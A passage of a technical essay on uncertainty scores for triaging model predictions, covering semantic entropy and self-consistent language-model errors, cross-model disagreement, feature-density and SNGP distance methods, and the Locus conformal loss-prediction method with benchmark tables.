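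semantic entropy = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

| Ten samples | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Split 5, 3 and 2 across three meanings | 50% | 1.49 |
| Split 9 and 1 | 90% | 0.47 |
| All the same, and right | 100% | 0 |
| All the same, and wrong | 100% | 0 |

A triage rule based on either score would treat the last two rows alike.

The sampling method also affects the scores. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small model that wrongly answered D to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0. When sampled five times, the model answered D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. A model that gave D a probability near 1 would almost never produce this mix, so the two scores probably come from different settings, such as a higher temperature (more random sampling) for the five samples.

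### What repeated sampling can measure

All the samples from one model come from the same weights, and so from the same probability distribution over answers. Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of that distribution but no information about whether it is right. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 99%, ten samples will all give that wrong answer about 90% of the time.

In the earlier formulas, the semantic entropy of one model corresponds to the entropy of a single ensemble member, whereas mutual information requires members with different weights. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) shows how semantic entropy can miss a shared error, using three programs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The programs worked in different ways, but all made the mistake of leaving the last element out of a count. Because they behaved identically,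 they formed one group with a semantic entropy of 0.

Many papers on language models call this kind of disagreement among a model's own answers aleatoric, but the term fits only loosely. A model that has not learned someone's date of birth may give a different date each time, even though the date is not random and the model could learn it from more training data.

### How often models repeat the same error

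In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers mean the same as the wrong answer the model gives with randomness switched off. They tested four open models on trivia and science questions. Semantic entropy separated self-consistent errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors.

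A result near chance is almost guaranteed by the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of variation. Token probabilities also did badly (0.46 to 0.63, compared with 0.65 to 0.86 for other errors), which is more informative because they played no direct part in the selection. Self-consistent errors did not become rarer in larger models, while other errors did, so resampling may miss a larger share of the remaining errors as models grow.

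*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of questions about financial data, found a similar pattern among three small models. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate, at 69.9%, but all eight samples agreed on a wrong answer for 19% of questions, which made up nearly two thirds of its errors. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate, at 60.1%, but its samples all agreed on a wrong answer for only 5% of questions.

Larger commercial models have the problem too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed samples that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. It also included a smaller check on Anthropic's Claude models, with 10 samples for each of 48 questions. The table gives error rates for the majority answer on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

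| Model | Error rate, all questions | Error rate where at least 80% of samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |

Accepting only answers with high agreement would barely have lowered GPT-4.1's error rate. Its samples reached 80% agreement in 77% of cases, so the score could do little to separate good answers from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.7's samples reached that level in 88% of cases. Some of the official answers to these questions may be wrong, which would inflate every error rate in the table.

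AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can also repeat their errors. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a Llama model several times on each task. On hard tasks, agents acted consistently in 61 cases, and automatic grading marked 52 of these wrong. About 70% of those 52 were genuine errors. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of coding agents, GPT-5 repeatedly produced the same kind of wrong fix on 19 of 50 tasks.

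Changing the prompt can expose some errors that resampling cannot. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content as before on only 56% of 48 questions, so some of the original agreement was due to the position of an option. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes errors that change with the prompt from errors that persist across prompts. The persistent errors probably come from misconceptions or incomplete knowledge in the training data, and shuffling the options would not expose them either.

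### Asking other models

Other models have different weights, so their answers may reveal an error that one model always makes. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer: Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The ten tasks included trivia, mathematics, translation and summarization, with 100 prompts per task. A separate program measured how similar any two answers were in meaning. From these similarities they computed three numbers:

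self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of a panel of models

cross-model term = total uncertainty − self-disagreement

Suppose the similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise. One model always answers "1912", while the four models on the panel always answer "1912", "1915", "1920" and "1921" respectively. Self-disagreement is 0 and total uncertainty is 0.75, so the cross-model term is also 0.75. If the whole panel answered "1912", all three numbers would be 0, even if the right year were 1915.

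To keep the number of answers equal, Hamidieh and colleagues compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one. Across all models and tasks, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.746 for total uncertainty and 0.707 for self-disagreement. The largest average gain on a single task was 0.15, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. On short factual questions, using total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, the cross-model term was, as intended, significantly higher for the wrong ones.

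The gain for triage was modest. This table gives results for five of the tasks, averaged over the five models.

| Task | Accuracy at 80% coverage, self-disagreement | Accuracy at 80% coverage, total uncertainty | AURC, self-disagreement | AURC, total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66.2% | 69.2% | 0.304 | 0.206 |
| TriviaQA | 69.0% | 70.2% | 0.254 | 0.208 |
| AmbigQA | 59.5% | 60.2% | 0.325 | 0.278 |
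| GSM8K (mathematics) | 54.8% | 54.2% | 0.391 | 0.335 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 75.0% | 73.0% | 0.220 | 0.195 |

AURC improved on all ten tasks, but a team that reviewed a fifth of the answers would have gained at most 3 percentage points in accuracy on any task and lost 2 on TruthfulQA.

### When several answers are right

Disagreement among one model's answers and disagreement between models are both misleading when a question has several right answers. If a model is asked to name a desert animal and gives four valid answers equally often, its semantic entropy is 2 bits, which is higher than that of a model whose answers split 5, 3 and 2.

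*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 539 sets of related questions. Each set had one question with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. The paper tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models and rated each score from 0 for a random ordering to 1 for a perfect one. All 16 did worse on the questions with several answers, and on a mix of vague and single-answer questions, than on the single-answer questions alone. Semantic entropy, for example, fell from 0.589 on the single-answer questions to 0.429 on those with several answers and 0.444 on the mix.

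Vague questions cause the opposite problem. The models almost never asked for clarification. They tended to repeat one interpretation, which kept the uncertainty low. Goloburda and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length before answering, which might detect the ambiguity more often.

### Facts that the training text rarely mentions

For a language model, the closest equivalent of a sparse region is a fact that rarely appears in the training text. Uncertainty rises for such facts. In the biographical data of *SpanUQ* (2026), average uncertainty was 0.48 for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views a month and 0.16 for those with more than 100,000. These averages are of the target values used to train an uncertainty detector, and page views only roughly indicate how often the training text mentions a subject.

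*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that errors rise as well. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on questions that depend on two facts. The model's error rate was 2.6% when it knew both facts and 27.7% when it knew only one, about ten times as high. The two studies used different models and questions, so their figures can't show how much faster errors grow than uncertainty. But if errors rose tenfold while uncertainty rose only threefold, the rise in uncertainty would be too small.

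Researchers can directly count how often the training text mentions something only if that text is public. In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used OLMo-2, which was trained on about 4 trillion tokens of public text, to compare rules for deciding when the model should look something up. For people and things that appeared at most 10 times in the training text, two rules based on the model's own uncertainty were hardly better than never looking anything up. A rule based on counts raised the share of exactly right answers by 10 to 17 percentage points.

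The uncertainty-based rules did trigger searches, so they may have failed partly because the searches came at the wrong moment or were for the wrong thing. The rules were competitive for entities with 11 to 1,000 mentions, but their results got worse again above 1,000, which Min and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

Counts do not always improve error detection much. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025), a simple classifier detected errors on trivia questions with 77.3% accuracy using token probabilities alone and 78.1% using both token probabilities and counts. The difference is well within the variation between runs.

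Questions about rare facts are especially risky when a common wrong answer is available. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that models' wrong answers were often more popular than the right ones, and that confidence was closely related to how often the answer appeared with the subject of the question. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the chosen option was, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular choices to 0.03 for the most popular. Accuracy that low suggests the popular options were nearly always decoys, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. Still, a model asked who wrote an obscure opera might wrongly name the same famous composer in every sample, which would give a semantic entropy of 0.

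### Errors that different models share

Other models might name the same composer. Language models from different companies train on overlapping text, so they can share errors, just as ensemble members can when they learn from the same data. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate the uncertainty when models share errors.

Estimates of how often different models share errors vary widely. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of one Qwen model were also self-consistent errors of a larger Llama model. Ding found much more overlap on multiple-choice questions. Of the 14 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10, or 71%, compared with the 38% expected from how often each model chose each letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions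 they both got wrong, which was not significantly more than expected. Ding's percentages are higher partly because they exclude questions that either model answered correctly, and because each question has only three wrong options.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority vote may have scored lower partly because it counted weaker models equally.

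Language models also make correlated errors when they forecast events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. If the three models' errors have equal variance, averaging the forecasts leaves (1 + 2 × 0.77) / 3, or about 85%, of that variance. If the errors were independent, it would leave 33%.

Better models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. In *HalluScore* (2026), the questions on which GPT-5 made factual errors often overlapped by less than 35% with those of other models, while two Claude models overlapped by 61.6%. This seems to point the other way, but GPT-5 made fewer errors, which limits the possible overlap, and two models can fail on the same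 question with different answers.

A team choosing a second model can measure how often it makes the same errors as the first on questions with known answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong and calculates the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. If at least one model is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, and both give the same wrong answer on 8 of those, the share is 40%. Comparing the models' answers could not flag those 8 errors.

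## Does measuring distance from the training data solve the problem?

Unlike dropout networks and ensembles, a distance score compares each new input with the training inputs. The simplest version is the distance to the nearest training example. Suppose an insurer's data contain only small cars of about 1,000 kg and vans of about 2,000 kg. A car of 1,500 kg is about 500 kg from the nearest example, whatever a model predicts for it. Many systems use the distance to the tenth or fiftieth nearest example instead, so that one stray record cannot make a sparse region look well covered.

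The result depends on how distance is measured. If the features are a car's weight in kilograms and its age in years, a difference of ten years counts the same as a difference of 10 kg. Rescaling the features helps, but an irrelevant feature such as paint colour then counts as much as weight. Raw pixels are worse, because moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes almost every value, so two pictures of the same apple can be further apart than a picture of an apple and a picture of a lorry. Most methods therefore measure distance between the features that a network computes in its later layers.

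### A density fitted to the features

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU), start from a trained classifier. They collect the features z of all training examples and compute the mean and covariance for each class, which gives one Gaussian, or bell-shaped cloud, per class. The density at a new input's features is

q(z) = Σ q(z | y) q(y)

where q(y) is the share of class y in the training data and q(z | y) is the height of its cloud at z. Low density counts as high epistemic uncertainty. Fitting the clouds takes one pass through the training data and needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

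Suppose there is a single feature and two equally common classes, centred at 0 and 10 with a standard deviation of 1. For the best classifier on these data, entropy and density behave very differently:

| Feature value | Entropy (bits) | Natural log of the density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −1.6 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −13.4 |
| 20 | 0.00 | −51.6 |

Both scores would flag the input at 5 for review, but only the density would flag the one at 20, where softmax is saturated. Under DDU, the user should not trust the prediction at all if the density is low. If the density is high, the softmax entropy shows whether the input is ambiguous.

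Keeping density and entropy as separate scores helped when Mukhoti and colleagues chose digits to label from a pool of 1,000 clear images and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Choosing images with low density gave 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images. Choosing by an ordinary network's entropy never gave much above 50%, because ambiguous digits also have high entropy and labelling them does little to improve the network.

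### A Gaussian process as the last layer

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, build a measure of distance from the training data into the network. Their method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process that takes the network's features as input. When an input's features are far from those of every training example, the logits move towards zero and their variance rises towards its prior value of 1, so the class probabilities become nearly equal.

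The variance is not purely a measure of distance, however. In the simplest case, n training examples all have the same features, and the network gives a class the probability p for each of them. At distance d from those features, the variance of that class's logit is approximately

v(d) = 1 − exp(−d²) × s / (1 + s), with s = n p(1 − p)

With 100 examples and p = 0.5, the variance at distance 0 is about 0.04. With p = 0.99 it is 0.50, because confidently classified examples reduce the variance much less. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer paper on SNGP, describes the variance as proportional to distance in feature space. This is a simplification, because the variance also depends on how confidently the examples are classified, and it levels off far from the data.

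SNGP predicts by drawing several sets of logits from this distribution, converting them to probabilities and averaging them. It is fast because it repeats only this small last step. On photographs sorted into ten classes, it took 6.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.9 for a plain network and 38.1 for an ensemble of ten networks.

### When a red lorry looks like a red apple

Distance in feature space is useful only if unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features. Suppose every red object in the training data is an apple. A network can then identify apples by colour and discard shape without losing accuracy on these data. If its only feature is redness, a red lorry and a red apple may both have the value 0.9. The distance between them is then zero, so the lorry gets the same high density and low Gaussian process variance as the apple. Adding more photographs of apples would make the lorry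 look even more familiar by these measures.

Researchers call this feature collapse. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues showed in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) that when a network learns features for a Gaussian process without constraints, the training objective pushes it to map distant inputs to the features of training examples. Feature collapse may be one reason why the Gaussian process uncertainty in NVIDIA's car tests rose so little on unfamiliar shapes. An ensemble might still disagree about the lorry if some members had kept information about shape and others about colour, but a distance score based on one network's features cannot recover information that the network has discarded.

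Liu and colleagues saw the effect in two-dimensional toy problems with a 12-layer network. When they added only the Gaussian process layer, uncertainty still depended strongly on an input's distance from the class boundary rather than its distance from the data.

### Limiting how far layers stretch and shrink distances

The usual remedy is to require the features h(x) to preserve distances approximately. For any two inputs,

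L₁ × input distance ≤ feature distance ≤ L₂ × input distance

with both constants above zero. The lower limit keeps the lorry away from the apple. The upper limit prevents tiny changes in the input from causing drastic changes in the features, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, explains.

Many networks contain residual layers, which add a correction to their input:

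h(x) = x + g(x)

If the correction g changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs, with α below 1, it can cancel at most that fraction of the distance. The layer's outputs are then between 1 − α and 1 + α times as far apart as its inputs. SNGP and DDU use spectral normalization to enforce this. At each training step, this method estimates the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch its input and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds a chosen limit.

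The guarantee weakens quickly with depth because the layers' factors multiply. With α = 0.5 and ten residual layers, the lower limit is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the upper limit is about 58. The guarantee therefore allows an apple and a lorry 10 units apart at the input to end up only 0.01 apart in feature space. Engineers also often set the limit on the weights well above 1, since other parts of the network rescale the outputs. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used a limit of 6 for SNGP in *probly*, a software library with a large benchmark. The proof gives no lower limit at that setting, so engineers have to test whether the features keep distant inputs apart.

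Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of SNGP separately on a chatbot task. They trained a language network on requests for 150 services and added requests that matched none of them.

| Network | AUROC for unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.897 |
| With spectral normalization only | 0.922 |
| With a Gaussian process layer only | 0.941 |
| With both (SNGP) | 0.969 |

Spectral normalization hardly affected accuracy in their photograph tests (95.9% for SNGP, 96.0% for the plain network), but it restricts the choice of network because the argument relies on residual layers. Mukhoti and colleagues tested DDU on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs selected to fool image classifiers. With a residual network, feature density had an AUROC of 0.594, compared with 0.555 for the mutual information of a three-network ensemble. With VGG-16, an older design without residual layers, feature density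 scored only 0.517 and the ensemble 0.566.

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the reduction in feature collapse to the residual connections themselves. Adding the distance limits improved detection of unfamiliar inputs on simple tasks, but not significantly on more complex ones. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) still uses these limits to keep a Gaussian process from becoming overconfident on new data.

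A more basic difficulty is that the limits depend on a distance between inputs, which for images is usually the distance between pixel values. Liu and colleagues argue that the two limits together tend to preserve meaningful differences. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, doubt that pixel distance means much for images. In their tests, stricter distance limits did not reliably produce better scores. I find their doubt more convincing, since a lower limit based on pixel distance also forces the features to keep differences in background and lighting.

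### Detecting unfamiliar images

Early results for feature density were good. With a network trained on ten classes of photographs, DDU distinguished house numbers from images of those classes with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for softmax entropy and 0.977 for the entropy of a five-network ensemble.

The probly benchmark, published in November 2026, has more mixed results. "Near" images show classes that resemble the familiar ones, and "far" images come from clearly different collections. Each ensemble has ten members, and the figures are AUROCs for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

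| Method | Ten classes, near | Ten classes, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| MC dropout | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

On the ten-class photographs, DDU roughly matched the ensemble while using only a single network. On ImageNet, it did much worse than a plain network on the near images. A photo of a dog of an unfamiliar breed shares most of its features with photos of familiar breeds, so it may well fall in a dense part of feature space.

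SNGP did worse than the plain network in all four columns, which contradicts the original results. The benchmark may understate SNGP's performance on ImageNet, because Hofman and colleagues started those networks from ordinary pretrained weights, learned without distance limits, and trained them for only 20 more epochs. This cannot explain the ten-class results, where they trained the networks from scratch.

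### Detecting errors

A score used for triage has to find errors, and the evidence that feature density does this is much weaker. Postels and colleagues tested several scores on corrupted photographs and on simulated street scenes with changing light and rain. They used AUROC to measure how well each score separated wrong predictions from right ones, counting each pixel of a street scene as one prediction.

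| Score | Ten-class photographs | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.854 |
| MC dropout | 0.866 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 0.673 | 0.467 |

Feature density was the worst score in both tests and worse than random on the street scenes. SNGP did better, probably because its score uses the predicted probabilities as well as distance. On the street scenes, SNGP and softmax entropy were practically equal, although Postels and colleagues say that SNGP consistently outperformed softmax entropy.

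The comparison is a little unfair to DDU, which uses softmax entropy to find ambiguous inputs and density only to decide whether to trust the classifier. It is a fair test of using density as the only triage score. The newer benchmark doesn't settle whether density works for that purpose, because Hofman and colleagues used DDU's softmax entropy, not its density, to accept or reject ImageNet predictions. DDU had the second-best result in the table's group for that task, with an area under the accuracy-rejection curve of 0.928, compared with 0.927 for the plain network and 0.935 for the ensemble.

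### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity would not rank errors correctly. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best possible score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is a ratio of two densities:

density of x among unfamiliar inputs / density of x among familiar inputs

This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. The ratio does not include the outcome, the prediction or the loss, so it would stay the same if the outcomes were noisier or if a bad model replaced a good one.

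Distance and error can come apart in either direction:

| Model and new case | Distance from the data | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to y = 2x for inputs from 0 to 10, used at x = 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Line fitted to y = x² for inputs from −1 to 1, used at x = 1 | almost 0 | about 2/3 |
| Next toss of a fair coin after 10,000 recorded tosses | 0 | wrong half the time |

The first model extrapolates perfectly because the true function stays straight. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with that prediction, though the training data would be equally consistent with a function that levelled off at x = 10. Most of the hospital networks likewise did well on patients from another database. The predictions in the other two rows would pass a distance check, because their errors come from misfit and noise.

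Density also doesn't measure the amount of evidence. A region with 0.1% of the training data contains 10 examples in a data set of 10,000 and 10,000 examples in one of 10 million. The region's density is the same in both cases, but the model could be well trained there in the second. A Gaussian process does take the number of examples into account.

Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods by how well their epistemic scores detected unfamiliar images, and again by how well those scores identified regret, the avoidable part of the expected loss. For classifying photographs into ten classes, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 with unfamiliar images near the training data and 0.04 with those far from it. For estimating people's ages from their faces, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47. A method's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images may therefore be a poor guide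 to how well it finds avoidable errors.

The most unfamiliar examples are not always the most useful to label. Hofman and colleagues used DDU to choose new training examples on an artificial data set with five classes. Choosing by low density gave an average accuracy of 0.693 over successive rounds, and choosing by DDU's softmax entropy gave 0.839. A plain network trained on random examples reached 0.875.

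### Combining distance with an error score

Liu and colleagues derive one way of combining the two kinds of information. Let w be the probability that an input comes from the same population as the training data. They show that the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss, for several common losses, is

w × the model's probabilities + (1 − w) × equal probabilities for all classes

If a two-class model gives a probability of 0.99 and w is 0.2, the combined probability is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.60. The entropy rises from 0.08 bits to 0.97, so triage would send the case for review. If w is close to 1, the combined entropy stays close to the model's own, so ambiguous cases that resemble the training data still go to a reviewer.

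The formula is deliberately pessimistic because it treats the model's prediction as worthless for unfamiliar inputs. When a model extrapolates well, this leads to unnecessary reviews. The formula also requires an estimate of w, and feature collapse can make that estimate far too high.

Under a simpler rule, the team reviews a case if its density is too low or its entropy is too high. The team can set the density threshold using held-out familiar data. If the threshold flags the least dense 1%, the team will review about 100 of every 10,000 familiar cases for low density. This doesn't determine how many unfamiliar cases the rule will catch, which depends on whether the network gives them features unlike those of familiar cases. *Locus*, the method in the next section, estimates the loss directly and uses density only to adjust that estimate.

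## Can the loss of each prediction be estimated directly?

Variance, entropy and distance from the training data are all substitutes for the size of the error. A team with spare labelled cases can instead measure its model's loss on each one and train a second model to predict the loss on new cases. Locus, a method by Barreto and colleagues, does this and then calibrates the predicted loss so that users can read it as an upper limit on the actual loss.

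### How Locus works

Locus leaves the deployed predictor g unchanged. It needs labelled cases that played no part in training g and that come from the population in which the team will use it. The team splits these cases at random into two halves and then takes five steps:

1. Compute the realized loss Z = L(g(X), Y) for every case, such as the absolute error of a predicted price.
2. Use the first half to fit a model of the loss given the input. Its output, F(z | x), is the estimated probability that the loss at input x is at most z.
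3. For each case in the second half, compute W = F(Z | X), the position of the actual loss within the predicted distribution.
4. Find the level t that 90% of these W values do not exceed. With n cases, t is the W value whose rank from the bottom is 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.
5. For a new input x, find the loss at which F(z | x) reaches t. This loss is the score, U(x).

The other 10% is α, the share of losses that may exceed their limits. The user can choose a different α. The default rule accepts a prediction if U(x) is at most the tolerance τ.

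Suppose that in an insurer's loss model, errors follow an exponential distribution with average m(x), so that F(z | x) = 1 − exp(−z/m(x)). If the model were right, 90% of errors would be below 2.3 times the average. But on the second half of the data, 90% of the W values are at most 0.95, so errors are larger than predicted. With t = 0.95, the limit becomes 3.0 times the average. For a claim with a predicted average error of 200 euros, the limit rises from about 460 to 600 euros. If the insurer tolerates errors of up to 500 euros, it would have accepted this claim before calibration but now reviews it.

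Calibration multiplies every limit in this example by 1.3, so the order of the claims stays the same and the quality of the ranking depends on the loss model.

A loss model can catch some errors that ensemble disagreement misses. Near x = 1, the straight lines fitted to x² in an earlier section agree with each other but are all wrong. A loss model could learn that error from calibration cases in the same region.

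However, the score is a quantile of the loss, so it can miss rare but very large losses. One patient in an earlier example had a 1% chance of a loss of 100, and another had a 40% chance of a loss of 1. Even with a perfect loss model and α = 10%, U would be 0 for the first patient and 1 for the second, although the first has the higher expected loss. The user would have to set α below 1% for the score to reflect the first patient's risk.

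### What the guarantee covers

If the calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution, then

P(Z ≤ U(X)) ≥ 1 − α

This holds however poor the loss model is. The new case's W value is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values, so it falls at or below t with probability at least 1 − α. Statisticians call this technique conformal calibration. With a poor loss model, the limits are too high for easy cases and too low for hard ones, but the overall share of losses within their limits is still right.

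A second guarantee follows from the first. If the system accepts a case, U is at most τ. If the loss on that case then exceeds τ, it must also exceed U, which happens with a probability of at most α. Therefore

P(accepted and Z > τ) ≤ α

The α here is a share of all cases, including those the system sends for review. Among the accepted cases, the bound on the share with unacceptable losses is α divided by the acceptance rate. If α is 10% and the system accepts 20% of cases, up to half of the accepted predictions could have unacceptable losses. If it accepts 10% of cases or fewer, all of the accepted predictions could have unacceptable losses.

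The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. Suppose 95% of cases come from a well-covered region, where 5% of losses exceed their limits, and the other 5% come from a sparse region, where every loss does. The overall rate is 9.75%, which satisfies the 10% guarantee even though the limits are useless in the sparse region. If that region's share of cases later grows to 20%, the overall rate rises to 24%. The guarantee no longer applies because the new cases come from a different distribution.

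Barreto and colleagues prove that the limit at a particular input approaches the correct one as calibration data accumulate, but only if the loss model converges to the true distribution there. This condition is hard to meet where data are sparse. Cabezas, Santos and colleagues point out in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) that no method can guarantee exact coverage at every input without strong assumptions.

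Users usually care most about the error rate among accepted cases, and Barreto and colleagues offer a separate procedure for this. It needs a further N labelled cases. Let a be the share of them that a given threshold accepts, and h the share that it accepts and that have losses above τ. The procedure chooses the highest threshold for which

(h + ε₁) / (a − ε₂) ≤ η

where η is the target error rate, and ε₁ and ε₂ are safety margins that shrink as N grows.

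For 95% confidence and N = 2,161, a tenth of the house-price data described below, the margins are large, at about 0.156 and 0.032. Even if the system accepted every case and none had a large loss, the ratio would be 0.16, so the procedure could not certify a target of 10%. If the system accepted half the cases and 5% of those had a large loss, certifying 10% would take about 120,000 labelled cases. Barreto and colleagues note that sharper inequalities would reduce the margins.

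*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) avoids the ratio by using a single average. Each accepted case contributes its loss minus the target, and each rejected case contributes zero. The average contribution is at most zero exactly when the average loss among accepted cases is at or below the target. If 20 of 100 cases are accepted, 10 of those are wrong and the target is 10%, the contributions add up to 10 − 20 × 0.1 = 8, so the rule misses the target. This approach also assumes that all cases are independent draws from one distribution.

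### Six houses

Barreto and colleagues illustrate Locus with house sales in King County, Washington. They predicted prices with a random forest and set the tolerance at an error of $70,000. They compared Locus with an estimate of the standard deviation of the price given the house's features, and with an isolation forest, which identifies outliers by how few random splits separate them from the other data. The table gives amounts in thousands of dollars.

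| Actual error | Estimated standard deviation | Locus limit, α = 50% | Locus limit, α = 10% | Locus decision | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,208.36 | 104.75 | 294.06 | 1,276.52 | review | outlier |
| 551.48 | 104.07 | 203.00 | 554.59 | review | normal |
| 187.83 | 17.15 | 38.64 | 188.92 | review | outlier |
| 12.97 | 31.17 | 24.87 | 67.21 | accept | normal |
| 11.91 | 25.10 | 17.27 | 43.58 | accept | outlier |
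| 2.85 | 76.95 | 17.94 | 67.93 | accept | outlier |

The third house sold for $150,000, and the model's prediction was $187,830 too high. Its estimated standard deviation was only $17,150, the lowest of the six. The prediction for the last house was off by just $2,850, although its standard deviation was $76,950. A review queue ordered by standard deviation would put the last house ahead of the third, whereas Locus puts the third house first.

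These rows show what can happen, but not how often. For all three houses that Locus sends for review, the actual error is below the 10% limit but within about 5% of it. That would be very unlikely in a random sample, so the examples were probably chosen to illustrate the method.

### The test on 13 datasets

The broader test used 13 standard regression datasets, with the tolerance set so that about 30% of all losses exceeded it. Barreto and colleagues fitted the loss model both with BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which adds up many small decision trees, and with a neural network using MC dropout. They chose each method's threshold on validation data to accept about 70% of cases, then measured the share of accepted test cases with losses above the tolerance. This share would be about 30% if cases were accepted at random and zero if they were ranked perfectly. The table gives the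 medians of 30 runs for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Isolation forest | Label variance | Locus with BART | Locus with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 34.8% | 26.6% | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| Wave-farm power | 34.8% | 23.0% | 15.2% | 8.9% |
| Medical spending | 36.4% | 24.8% | 15.7% | 14.3% |
| Power-plant output ("cycle") | 28.9% | 29.7% | 27.5% | 28.7% |
| Pupils' test scores ("star") | 29.1% | 29.0% | 29.0% | 28.6% |

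The improvement is large on the first three datasets. The isolation forest did worse there than random acceptance would have, which fits the earlier finding that unfamiliar inputs do not necessarily have large errors.

No method helped much on "star". If the size of the error hardly depends on the recorded features, no score based on those features can rank the errors well. With BART, Locus only tied with label variance on "star". A dropout version with an adjustment for sparse regions, described below, did worse than the isolation forest on both "cycle" (29.2%) and "star" (29.3%). These results contradict Barreto and colleagues' claim that Locus did substantially better than both baselines on every dataset.

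The acceptance rates were also not always equal. Label variance accepted 81% of the test cases on house prices and 92% on "cycle". At 92%, even a perfect ranking would leave 24% of the accepted cases above the tolerance. On house prices, with an equal acceptance rate, label variance would probably have left between 24% and 27% of the accepted cases above the tolerance, still clearly worse than Locus.

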